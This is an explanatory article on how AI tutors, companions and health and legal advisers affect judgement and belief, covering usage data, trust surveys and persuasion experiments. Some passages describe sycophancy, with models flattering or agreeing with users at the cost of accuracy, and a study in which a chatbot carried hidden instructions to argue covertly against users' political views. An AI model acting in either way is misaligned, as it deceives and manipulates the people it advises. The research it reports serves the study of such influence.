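# AI tutors, companions, and health and legal advisers: their influence on judgement and belief at scale

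## What AI advisers are and how widely they are used

An AI adviser is a conversational AI system that people use as a tutor, a companion, or a source of health, legal or personal advice. It generates answers using a language model, a system trained on text to produce replies. Some companies build advisers for a single role, but the best-known one, ChatGPT, is a general-purpose system that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. By September 2026 OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Researchers disagree about what happens to people's judgement and beliefs when so many of them take lessons, comfort and advice from a handful of language models.

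### Four roles, often one system

A student who keeps getting the wrong answer to a quadratic equation pastes her working into an AI tutor and asks where it goes wrong. The tutor points out a dropped minus sign and, if she asks, gives the full solution. An AI companion has a different role. When a man writes at one in the morning that nobody has called him all week, it replies with a few sympathetic lines and asks about his day.

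Someone whose left hand has gone numb asks an AI adviser whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. The reply includes likely causes, a question about when the numbness began and a list of signs that call for an ambulance. A tenant uploads a photograph of an eviction notice and asks how many days he has. He gets an explanation of the notice, a probable deadline and a suggestion to call a local advice centre.

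An AI adviser can switch between these roles within a single conversation, usually without a change of model, and nothing on the screen marks the switch. If the tenant adds that he has not slept for a week and his chest feels tight, the next reply is health advice, and the one after that may be comfort.

Many people use the same AI system for both companionship and advice. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adult internet users for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University. It found that 27% had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. YouGov asked 1,000 of these "AI companion users" further questions. Of this group, 67% had also used their chatbot for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 39% for thinking about their career or education, and 30% for legal matters. One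 in nine had used it to explore how to vote. The figures imply that about 18% of American adults online have used an AI system both for social or emotional interaction and for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle.

### How a reply comes about

The model behind an AI adviser is trained before the user types anything. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and the model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word.) After "the landlord must give the tenant 14", the function gives "days" a high probability and "bananas" a tiny one. Everything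 the model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor adviser, so the developer trains it further to give good replies. One method is to show it questions paired with ideal answers. Another is to reward answers that match a known solution, which works well in mathematics. A third, preference training, adjusts the model towards replies that human raters prefer, or that score highly under a model that predicts their ratings. Developers also use this further training to make the model avoid harmful replies.

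When a user sends a question, the model also receives the earlier part of the conversation and the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. These instructions accompany every query and can set the tone or rule out certain topics. Many products also keep a memory, made up of notes about the user or extracts from past conversations, and the software adds the relevant parts to the input. If a user mentioned a newborn in March, a reply in June may take the child into account. Some systems also search the web and add what they find. The model then builds its reply one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

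Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights, and so gets the same knowledge, gaps and habits of tone that both stages of training produced. Users of one product also largely share the same standing instructions. Their answers can still differ because of the question, the rest of the conversation, stored memory, search results and random sampling. Users can often change the tone too, but *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 75% of people who used AI chatbots at least weekly kept the default tone settings.

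The shared part also changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI has run ChatGPT on a series of models since launch, and occasionally updates the weights and the system prompt. Each update reaches every user of that version, whether or not they notice.

### What people use them for

The fullest account of what people ask ChatGPT dates from September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and is already out of date. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that no person read them. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages. They were counted under practical guidance, a category that also includes how-to advice, creative ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Its share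 of messages held steady at about 29%. The category closest to companionship was self-expression, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of all messages, and games and role play 0.4%.

Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal matters would be about 50 million a day, and the 10.2% that are requests for teaching would be nearly 270 million.

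The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49% as "asking", which means seeking information or advice to become better informed or make better decisions. In another 40% the user wanted a task done, and in 11% the user was only expressing something. Asking, the kind of use that bears most directly on judgement, remained the largest category outside work in 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

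OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release. The October 2026 edition, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on accounts that individuals manage, and omits company accounts. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026).

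These figures do not form a continuous series with the older ones. The 2025 paper put writing at 36% in July 2024, while the new series puts it at 34%. The paper also put work at 27% of messages in June 2025, so combining the two series would make work use appear to rise, although it falls within each. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, pointed out a similar mismatch for information-seeking, which now makes up about one message in five and has grown less than the earlier data suggested. Practical guidance has the steadiest share in both series.

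OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare in January 2026, and that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or around 200 million people, asked about it in any given week. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI also uses the document to argue for policies that would help it sell into healthcare, and the data do not cover what the patients did next.

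The education figures have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that people test their own knowledge in as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week. In the full report of the same title (OpenAI, 2026), 58% of those conversations included the learner's own attempt at an answer. But according to the report, its wider homework data do not yet show how much is productive practice and how much is looking for quick answers.

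All these counts come from one company. The Signals data (OpenAI, 2026) exclude users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of having their data used for training. School pupils who use AI for homework and teenagers who use AI companions are therefore mostly missing.

### How far people trust them

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025 and asked how far they trusted information from six kinds of source. Each person answered about two of six subjects, so each row below is based on roughly 670 people. The figures are the percentages who trusted each source at least somewhat.

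| Subject | Experts | Online search | Friends and family | AI chatbots | Newspapers and TV | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 97 | 82 | 80 | 67 | 42 | 19 |
| Legal matters | 97 | 85 | 76 | 69 | 42 | 18 |
| Elections | 87 | 79 | 80 | 63 | 56 | 27 |
| Personal relationships | 78 | 48 | 90 | 38 | 30 | 18 |

About two thirds of respondents trusted a chatbot on health and law, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. They trusted doctors and lawyers far more, but a chatbot is free and answers immediately, and people may well settle for one if they trust it enough.

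The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but its members were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 93% had used an AI chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Since users trust chatbots more than non-users do, the figures probably overstate trust across the UK.

Among survey respondents who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them for personal or emotional support at least occasionally, while 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of messages. Someone who sends a hundred messages about recipes and spreadsheets and two about a failing marriage would be included in the 31%, but only two of their 102 messages would count towards the 1.9%.

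### How researchers measure influence

Influence means a change in what a person believes, values or does that the AI adviser caused. Causation is hard to establish from surveys. In the Oxford data, regular users' odds of trusting a chatbot were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the subject, after Enock and Margetts adjusted for age, gender, education and politics. Using chatbots may build trust, but it is just as possible that trusting people took them up sooner, or that being at ease with technology leads to both. A single round of answers is consistent with all three explanations.

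It is hard to tell from usage records whether people are coming to rely more on AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. They could have become more reliant on ChatGPT, or they could have been responding to features added in the meantime.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people at random to use the AI adviser or to join a control group without it. With enough participants, chance spreads trusting and technically minded people evenly across both groups, so a clear difference in results must come from the adviser. The size of that difference depends heavily on what the control group gets instead. Students with an AI tutor may learn more than students with no help, but less than those with a human teacher or a good textbook.

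In education, the most telling outcome to measure is how students do on a test without AI after a period of learning with it, because a score earned with AI partly measures the AI. In studies of advice, researchers look for calibration, which means relying on an adviser in proportion to how often it is right. If a system is wrong one time in five, a well-calibrated person would neither accept every answer nor ignore the system altogether.

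Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group, so that they can compare studies that used different tests:

effect = (average of the AI group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

If scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points and the AI group averages 3 points more, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient picks the right level of care, the natural unit is the percentage point. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, but it is also a 25% increase, and headline writers tend to use the larger number.

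An effect too small for any one person to notice can still matter across a population. A change of one percentage point among 1.2 billion users is 12 million people. But that figure is right only if a result from a few hundred volunteers, using one version of one model for a few weeks, holds for everyone else. Trials also compare individuals, and when nearly everyone consults the same few models, there is no unaffected society to compare with.

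Studies of belief differ in whether researchers tell the model to persuade. In instructed persuasion, they tell it to move participants towards a set position, for example that rent control works. These experiments measure how far the model can shift beliefs when someone directs it to. Other experiments leave the model to its default behaviour, as when a tenant asks what rent control is, and these are closer to ordinary use. A large effect in the first kind of study does not show that everyday conversations change anyone's mind, but it is still relevant to them because a company could put the same order into the model's standing instructions, where users would not see it.

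### Four views of the effect

Optimists argue that tutoring and professional advice have always been scarce and expensive, and that giving nearly everyone access to them does more good than the errors do harm. Sceptics reply that people weigh what a chatbot tells them against other sources and their own experience, so chatbots have less influence than either enthusiasts or critics suppose. Some critics argue that preference training leads to sycophancy, in which models agree with or flatter users even when this makes their advice less accurate or less useful, and that people come away pleased but badly advised. Others worry less about any single conversation than about how many people use the same model, because those people may make the same mistakes (correlated error) and grow more alike in their views, ideas and wording (homogenisation).

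## The view that wider access to expert help outweighs the harm

Optimists hold that an AI adviser should be compared with the help a person would otherwise get. That is often a web search or nothing, and seldom a good doctor, lawyer or tutor.

In *The Best Available Human Standard*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, asks whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. In education, health care and mental health, he writes, "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the strongest public model, and Mollick did not think AI could yet work well or safely in any of these fields. He wanted professionals to test it quickly because people were already using it without them.

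Some doctors now make the case more boldly. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that bad things may happen, but told the Axios newsletter *Future of Health Care* (2026) that "the status quo is dangerous". He asks what the patient would have done without the AI. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to Covid under President Biden, told the same newsletter that it was "absurd" to require chatbots to match a physician when they are so much more convenient. Jha does not think chatbots are ready to diagnose illness, but he expects people to use them for it anyway, since people already use Google, which he considers much worse.

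Sateesh Nori spent decades representing tenants in New York City's housing courts and now develops AI tools for low-income clients at Just-Tech. In testimony, he argued that most Americans will never have a lawyer for a housing or debt problem, and that people use AI tools "because there is no alternative". The New York State Bar Association printed his testimony in its *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026).

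### The help people go without

In education, the argument goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), in which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom described experiments by two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago. They randomly assigned schoolchildren to an ordinary class of about 30, a class of the same size with regular tests and extra work on whatever a pupil had got wrong, or a good tutor for one to three pupils. The average tutored pupil finished two standard deviations ("sigma") above the average of the ordinary class, ahead of 98% of its pupils. Bloom thought one-to-one tutoring "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale". The two-sigma problem is his challenge to find an affordable way to get the same result.

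Bloom's two-sigma gain is a poor forecast of what more tutoring would achieve. The lessons covered only probability and map-making, in 11 class periods over three weeks. Tutored pupils also took regular tests and did corrective work, and large classes that did the same gained one standard deviation without tutors. The assessment company No More Marking titled its critique *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*.

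A later programme in Houston had an effect a fifth the size of Bloom's. Secondary pupils who received intensive maths tutoring did 0.4 standard deviations better than untutored pupils in the same schools, according to EdSurge's *Personalization and the 2 Sigma Problem* (2014). That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 66% of it. The programme, which included four other reforms, reportedly cost $29 million a year for nine schools. The effect is still worth having, but few school systems can afford it at that price.

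The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) funds legal aid organisations across the United States. Its report *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) used a survey of more than 5,000 adults to estimate the unmet need for legal help. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had affected them substantially, such as evictions, debts and disputes over benefits. When people took an eligible problem to an LSC-funded organisation, it turned them away about half the time for lack of resources.

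But for most of the 92%, people never sought legal help. They sought it for only a quarter of these problems. Among those who had let a problem go without seeking help, 46% mentioned cost as a reason. Yet people with incomes at least four times the poverty line sought help for only 32% of their problems, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may not have realised that the law could help them. This arguably strengthens the optimists' case, because a tenant can describe a broken boiler to an AI adviser without first deciding that it is a legal matter.

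David Bonebrake, a senior official at LSC, also describes a "self-help gap", in which people lack good tools for handling a case themselves. LSC's *Technology Summit Report 2024-2025* recommends supporting such tools, which include AI chatbots. One chatbot in central Florida had more than 3,000 conversations in three months, according to LawNext's *LSC Issues Blueprint for Narrowing the Justice Gap Through Technology Innovation* (2026). That figure shows demand, but it doesn't measure how many people kept their homes. Margaret Hagan, who runs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, told LSC that it was time to show that the tools work. LSC does not expect technology alone to close the gap.

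In health, the best-known figures come from OpenAI's January 2026 report, which said that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health care each day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, which first reported the figure, initially attributed it to Americans alone. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

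OpenAI's report is weaker evidence of unmet need than it looks. Seven in ten American health conversations fall outside clinic hours, but an even spread over day and night would give about the same share, because the report's clinic hours, 8am to 5pm, make up only 38% of the week, or 27% if clinics close at weekends. The report's state-by-state table of health messages from hospital deserts is labelled as covering a month, but it adds up to about 555,000, which is close to the total given for a week. One of the labels may be wrong, and the true weekly number could be a quarter of the published one. Even in Wyoming, which ranks first, only about 4% of health messages appear to come from hospital deserts.

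Surveys of users offer firmer evidence. PBS reported that about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours, and about three in ten did not want to pay for a doctor's visit. In the *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was wanting a quick answer. Being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%. Many people who use AI for health therefore have nowhere else to turn, but they are not the typical users.

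The link with poor access is clearest in mental health. In the same poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. There was no such difference for physical health. A shortage of affordable therapy would explain this pattern, though uninsured people also tend to be younger, and younger people use AI more. Only 42% of those who had asked AI about their mental health later saw a professional, so the chatbot may have been the only help some of the others got.

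### From unmet need to total benefit

The optimists' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people need expert help and do not get it.
2. Once an AI adviser exists, each further consultation costs almost nothing.
3. The help is at least as good as what the person would otherwise have had.
4. Therefore, the total benefit grows with use.

Nori told the bar association that the marginal cost of another client "approaches zero". Evidence from tutoring supports this for small models, but much less for the largest. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which AI and human tutors prepared students for the GRE, a graduate-school entrance exam, put the market price of a human tutor at $75 an hour. The computing for an AI session, which included an hour of teaching, a lesson plan and practice problems, cost between 6.7 cents and $21.24, depending on the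 model.

Most of the dispute is about the quality of the help. Trials of AI tutoring, health advice and legal advice test this directly, but what people would realistically use instead is changing. Many search engines now put an AI-generated summary above their results, so someone who searches the web instead of asking an AI adviser may still get an AI answer.

To help someone, good advice also has to change what they do. The Axios writer recounts how her husband spent a night describing his abdominal pain to ChatGPT. It listed gallbladder trouble as a possibility from the start, and in his words it was "begging" him to go to the emergency room. He stayed at home because he did not want to wake his wife and baby over what might be heartburn. In the morning he went to urgent care, and he later had his gallbladder removed. The advice was right, and probably better than anything else available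 at that hour, but he got little benefit from it.

### A worked example with a million users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people each ask an AI adviser one important health question. For 2% of them, the answer leads to earlier treatment and saves five days of illness each, for a total of 100,000 days, or 0.1 days per user. But the adviser also wrongly reassures a few people who have dangerous conditions, and each of them loses ten years of healthy life, or 3,650 days.

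net benefit = users × (average everyday benefit − rate of extra serious harm × loss per harm)

"Extra" means beyond the harm these people would have suffered with a web search or no help.

| Rate of extra serious harm | People harmed per million | Days lost | Net result in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 36,500 | +63,500 |
| 1 in 36,500 | about 27 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 182,500 | −82,500 |

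The result depends on the rate of extra serious harm, which is the hardest number to measure. A trial with several thousand people has a fair chance of detecting that 2% more of them recover early, but almost no chance of telling ten serious harms in a million from fifty. By a standard rule of thumb, a study that finds no cases among *n* people can rule out only rates above about 3 in *n*. Researchers would therefore have to follow about 110,000 users and find no serious harm to be confident that the rate was below the break-even point.

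The extra harm can also be negative, and many optimists believe it is. If the adviser wrongly reassures 50 people but sends 60 to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, it prevents more serious harm than it causes, in addition to its everyday benefit. Lawsuits and news stories are a poor guide to this balance because a family can sue over bad advice but may never know that good advice saved someone.

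More users make the total gain or loss larger. With a billion users, the bottom row of the table becomes a loss of 82.5 million days. Wider use therefore increases the total benefit only if the average user gains, and continues to gain as use spreads to people who have good alternatives.

### Replacing professionals, and reaching people who already have help

Critics object that people use AI advisers in place of professionals, not only when they would otherwise have had no advice. West Health-Gallup measured this in *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users of AI for health said its advice had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Gallup projects this to 14 million adults. That looks too high, since the same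 survey found that only a quarter of adults had ever used AI for health, and 14% of a quarter would be about nine million. The survey also doesn't show how many of the missed visits were for minor problems such as a cold, where skipping an appointment saves everyone time, and how many were for symptoms such as chest pain, where it could be fatal.

In legal aid, the objection is that AI may miss needs that clients don't mention. Someone who asks only what time her court hearing is may also need childcare, transport or protection from a violent partner. A skilled intake worker will find that out, but sceptics quoted by the bar association doubt that current AI can. The association's committee also warned that funders should not expect legal aid offices to "do more with less staff".

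Nori replies that lawyers have no reason to fear for their jobs, because they lack the capacity to meet all the existing need. In health, most people use AI alongside a doctor. Of recent users, 59% had used it for research before a visit, 56% had used it after one, and 46% said it had made them more confident talking to a provider. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) argues that AI should support clinicians and free their time, and that the law should forbid AI systems to pose as licensed professionals. The bar association's committee would start with tools for staff and later add tools for clients, with a way to reach a human. These rules are sensible for clinics and legal aid offices, but they do little for someone using a general-purpose chatbot at home.

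Another objection is that the benefits may go mainly to people who are already well served. In June 2026, 48% of upper-income Americans used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those on lower incomes, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). So did 44% of graduates, compared with 23% of people with no education beyond high school. Given the income gap, each lower-income user would have to gain about 1.7 times as much as each upper-income user for the two groups to benefit equally per head.

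Poorer users more often lack an alternative to AI. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Mollick argued that the best model was free to almost everyone, so a child in Uganda had the same AI as an investment bank, but he added that this might not last. The most expensive tutor in *StudentBench* cost more than 300 times as much as the cheapest, which gives companies a reason to keep the costly models for paying customers.

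OpenAI says the benefits must be broadly shared, and points to a chatbot that told patients about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. In a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for PrEP, those who used the chatbot were three times as likely to start taking the medicine as those who did not, and 80% of users came from racial and ethnic minorities. But patients chose whether to use the chatbot, and those already interested in PrEP were probably more likely to do so. The study is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can reach people clinics struggle to reach than that it changed what they did.

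## The view that people weigh advice sensibly and influence is limited

Sceptics doubt that people do what AI advisers tell them, which optimists and critics both tend to assume. The sceptics would not be surprised by the man who stayed at home with gallbladder pain while ChatGPT urged him to go to hospital.

Earlier fears of mass influence turned out to be exaggerated. In the 1950s, Americans worried that cinemas could sell Coca-Cola by flashing its name on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and that captors in the Korean War could turn prisoners into communists by starving them, keeping them awake and making them read Mao. In an early 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, said that a man who wanted to sell books had made up the claims about subliminal advertising, and that the brainwashing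 did not work. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, takes a similar view of fears that AI will swing elections, although he expects AI to erode trust in institutions. These precedents are only a partial guide to AI, which can answer questions, unlike a subliminal advert.

### How people check what they hear

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues from evolution that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit from it on average. If our ancestors had believed everything they heard, liars would have exploited them, and natural selection would have favoured people who stopped listening. But humans rely on one another's word far more than other apes do, so Mercier infers that they must be good at telling useful messages from harmful ones, an ability he calls open vigilance.

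People first compare a message with what they already believe. They doubt a neighbour who reports an elephant in the garden, but they may accept a surprising claim if the argument for it is good or if they trust the source. Trust depends partly on competence, so people listen to someone who has fixed their computer before when it breaks again. It also depends on motive, so people don't believe a friend who advises them to fold when the two are playing poker against each other. Over time, sources that mislead people lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to be accurate.

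When people are too tired or distracted to make these checks, Mercier says, they mostly keep the view they had. He therefore thinks that people reject good information more often than they accept bad information. In one kind of experiment, participants estimate something such as the length of the Nile, see another person's estimate and may then revise their own:

revised estimate = own estimate + *w* × (other estimate − own estimate)

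According to Mercier, the weight people give to someone else's estimate (*w*) averages about one third. Someone who guessed 5,000 miles and then saw a guess of 3,000 would move to about 4,300. If both people are equally well informed, splitting the difference would usually be better, so people are somewhat too stubborn. But an average cannot show whether they are well calibrated.

Health is an awkward case for Mercier. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, and he admits he cannot fully explain why homeopathy is so popular in France. He thinks sick people want to do something, and because most ailments clear up on their own, useless treatments seem to work. This may mean that patients are not gullible, but it also means that experience is a poor check on health advice, including advice from AI.

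Marcus Kubsch (2026) raises a further problem in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, which is that AI writes fluent, confident prose whether or not it is right, and readers take fluency as a sign of competence. Motives can be just as hard to judge. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. This supports Mercier's claim that people discount messages from interested parties, but it also suggests that participants had not fully allowed for the chatbot's motive until they were told about it.

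### Persuasion needs an audience

Most political campaigning changes few votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), combined 40 field experiments and found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. They did find effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect, but it tended to fade. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people and found consistently small effects. However, most voters in these studies already favoured a party, while a tenant seeking advice about an eviction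 notice may have no view about housing law.

AI conversations have much larger effects in experiments, but the researchers recruit the audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In the first experiment, 5,198 paid participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. Both Claude and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

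The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. Spending $200 on adverts on Meta's platforms produced only 55 conversations. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advert, but only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. The researchers worked out what it would cost to win a vote:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

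Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on the recruitment method. If 5% of users changed their minds, as in the five-week follow-up, each persuaded voter would cost $48 to $74. A video advert costs about 5 cents per view, so if it persuades 0.05% of viewers, each persuaded voter would cost about $100.

The chatbot comes out cheaper than video adverts only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full experimental effect in real use, while the adverts would keep 1% of theirs. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked how much of a video's effect would survive on YouTube. The median was 14%. If both kept the same share, adverts would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper per voter, because a view costs so much less than a conversation. People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than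 people waiting for a video to start, but nobody knows how much more.

Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, notes that the winner of an election or policy dispute is often the side that persuades more people. An experiment with one persuader leaves out this competition. Even without an organised reply, more than half of the effect in the tuition experiment had disappeared after five weeks.

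Newer models are better at persuading people once a conversation starts. In experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), AI raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate in a short video. The sceptics' argument that AI has little influence on politics therefore depends increasingly on how rarely people have such conversations.

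### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

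| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw it. Rare exposure was only part of the reason for the small effect, since even users who saw the argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 SD. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

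The tenfold gap in the table probably makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.1 SD, although that comparison was not randomised. The hidden instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a company could go further by training a model to persuade.

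Studies of behaviour show a similar divide between advice and persuasion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. By contrast, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models instructed to persuade raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers cautioned that such conversations may be hard to scale outside a paid survey.

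### DeliberationBench and acceptable influence

Models can also change people's views without being told to persuade them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured this default influence and proposed a test of whether it is acceptable. Their 4,088 American participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered subjects from a wealth tax to whether chatbots should be allowed to cause offence. Three quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic for an average of ten minutes, while a control group talked about travel.

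Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The averages overstate the models' influence because they count movement in either direction and include the drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice. Still, views shifted significantly more than in the control group, though less than in earlier experiments that instructed models to persuade.

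Hewitt and colleagues compared these shifts with the results of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens state their views before and after reading balanced briefing materials, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning competing experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01), but the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel.

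However, opinions did not converge as they had in the polls. Deliberation had reduced the spread of opinion by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the spread was about 0.1 points wider and the party gap had barely changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' sycophancy may explain why opinions did not converge, but they did not test this.

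The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed small differences.

The argument for using deliberative polls as a standard is that people who disagree about a wealth tax will not agree on which way an AI adviser should move opinion, but they may agree on what a fair process looks like. In a deliberative poll, people hear from opponents, learn relevant facts and change their minds for reasons they accept. Hewitt and colleagues would treat AI conversations moving opinion in the same direction as the polls as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable, but they do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

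This standard is more useful for flagging possible manipulation than for ruling it out. A chatbot that exaggerated the benefits of solar power could pass by moving people the same way as a careful debate about energy. A mismatch deserves investigation, but it does not prove manipulation, because the chatbot may have offered better information than the poll did. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Deliberative polls do not cover personal decisions, such as whether a particular woman should leave her husband or see a doctor about a numb hand.

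The results only partly support the sceptics. The match with deliberation suggests that people respond to reasons, but influence is hard to call limited when 44% of people report changing their views after about ten minutes.

### When people ask for the advice

Unlike a campaign's audience, people choose to consult AI advisers. They do so often, and on many questions they have no firm view. Someone with a numb hand may know too little about nerves to judge the answer, see no motive for the chatbot to mislead her, and remember that it was right about her boiler, so a wrong answer could pass every one of Mercier's checks. AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

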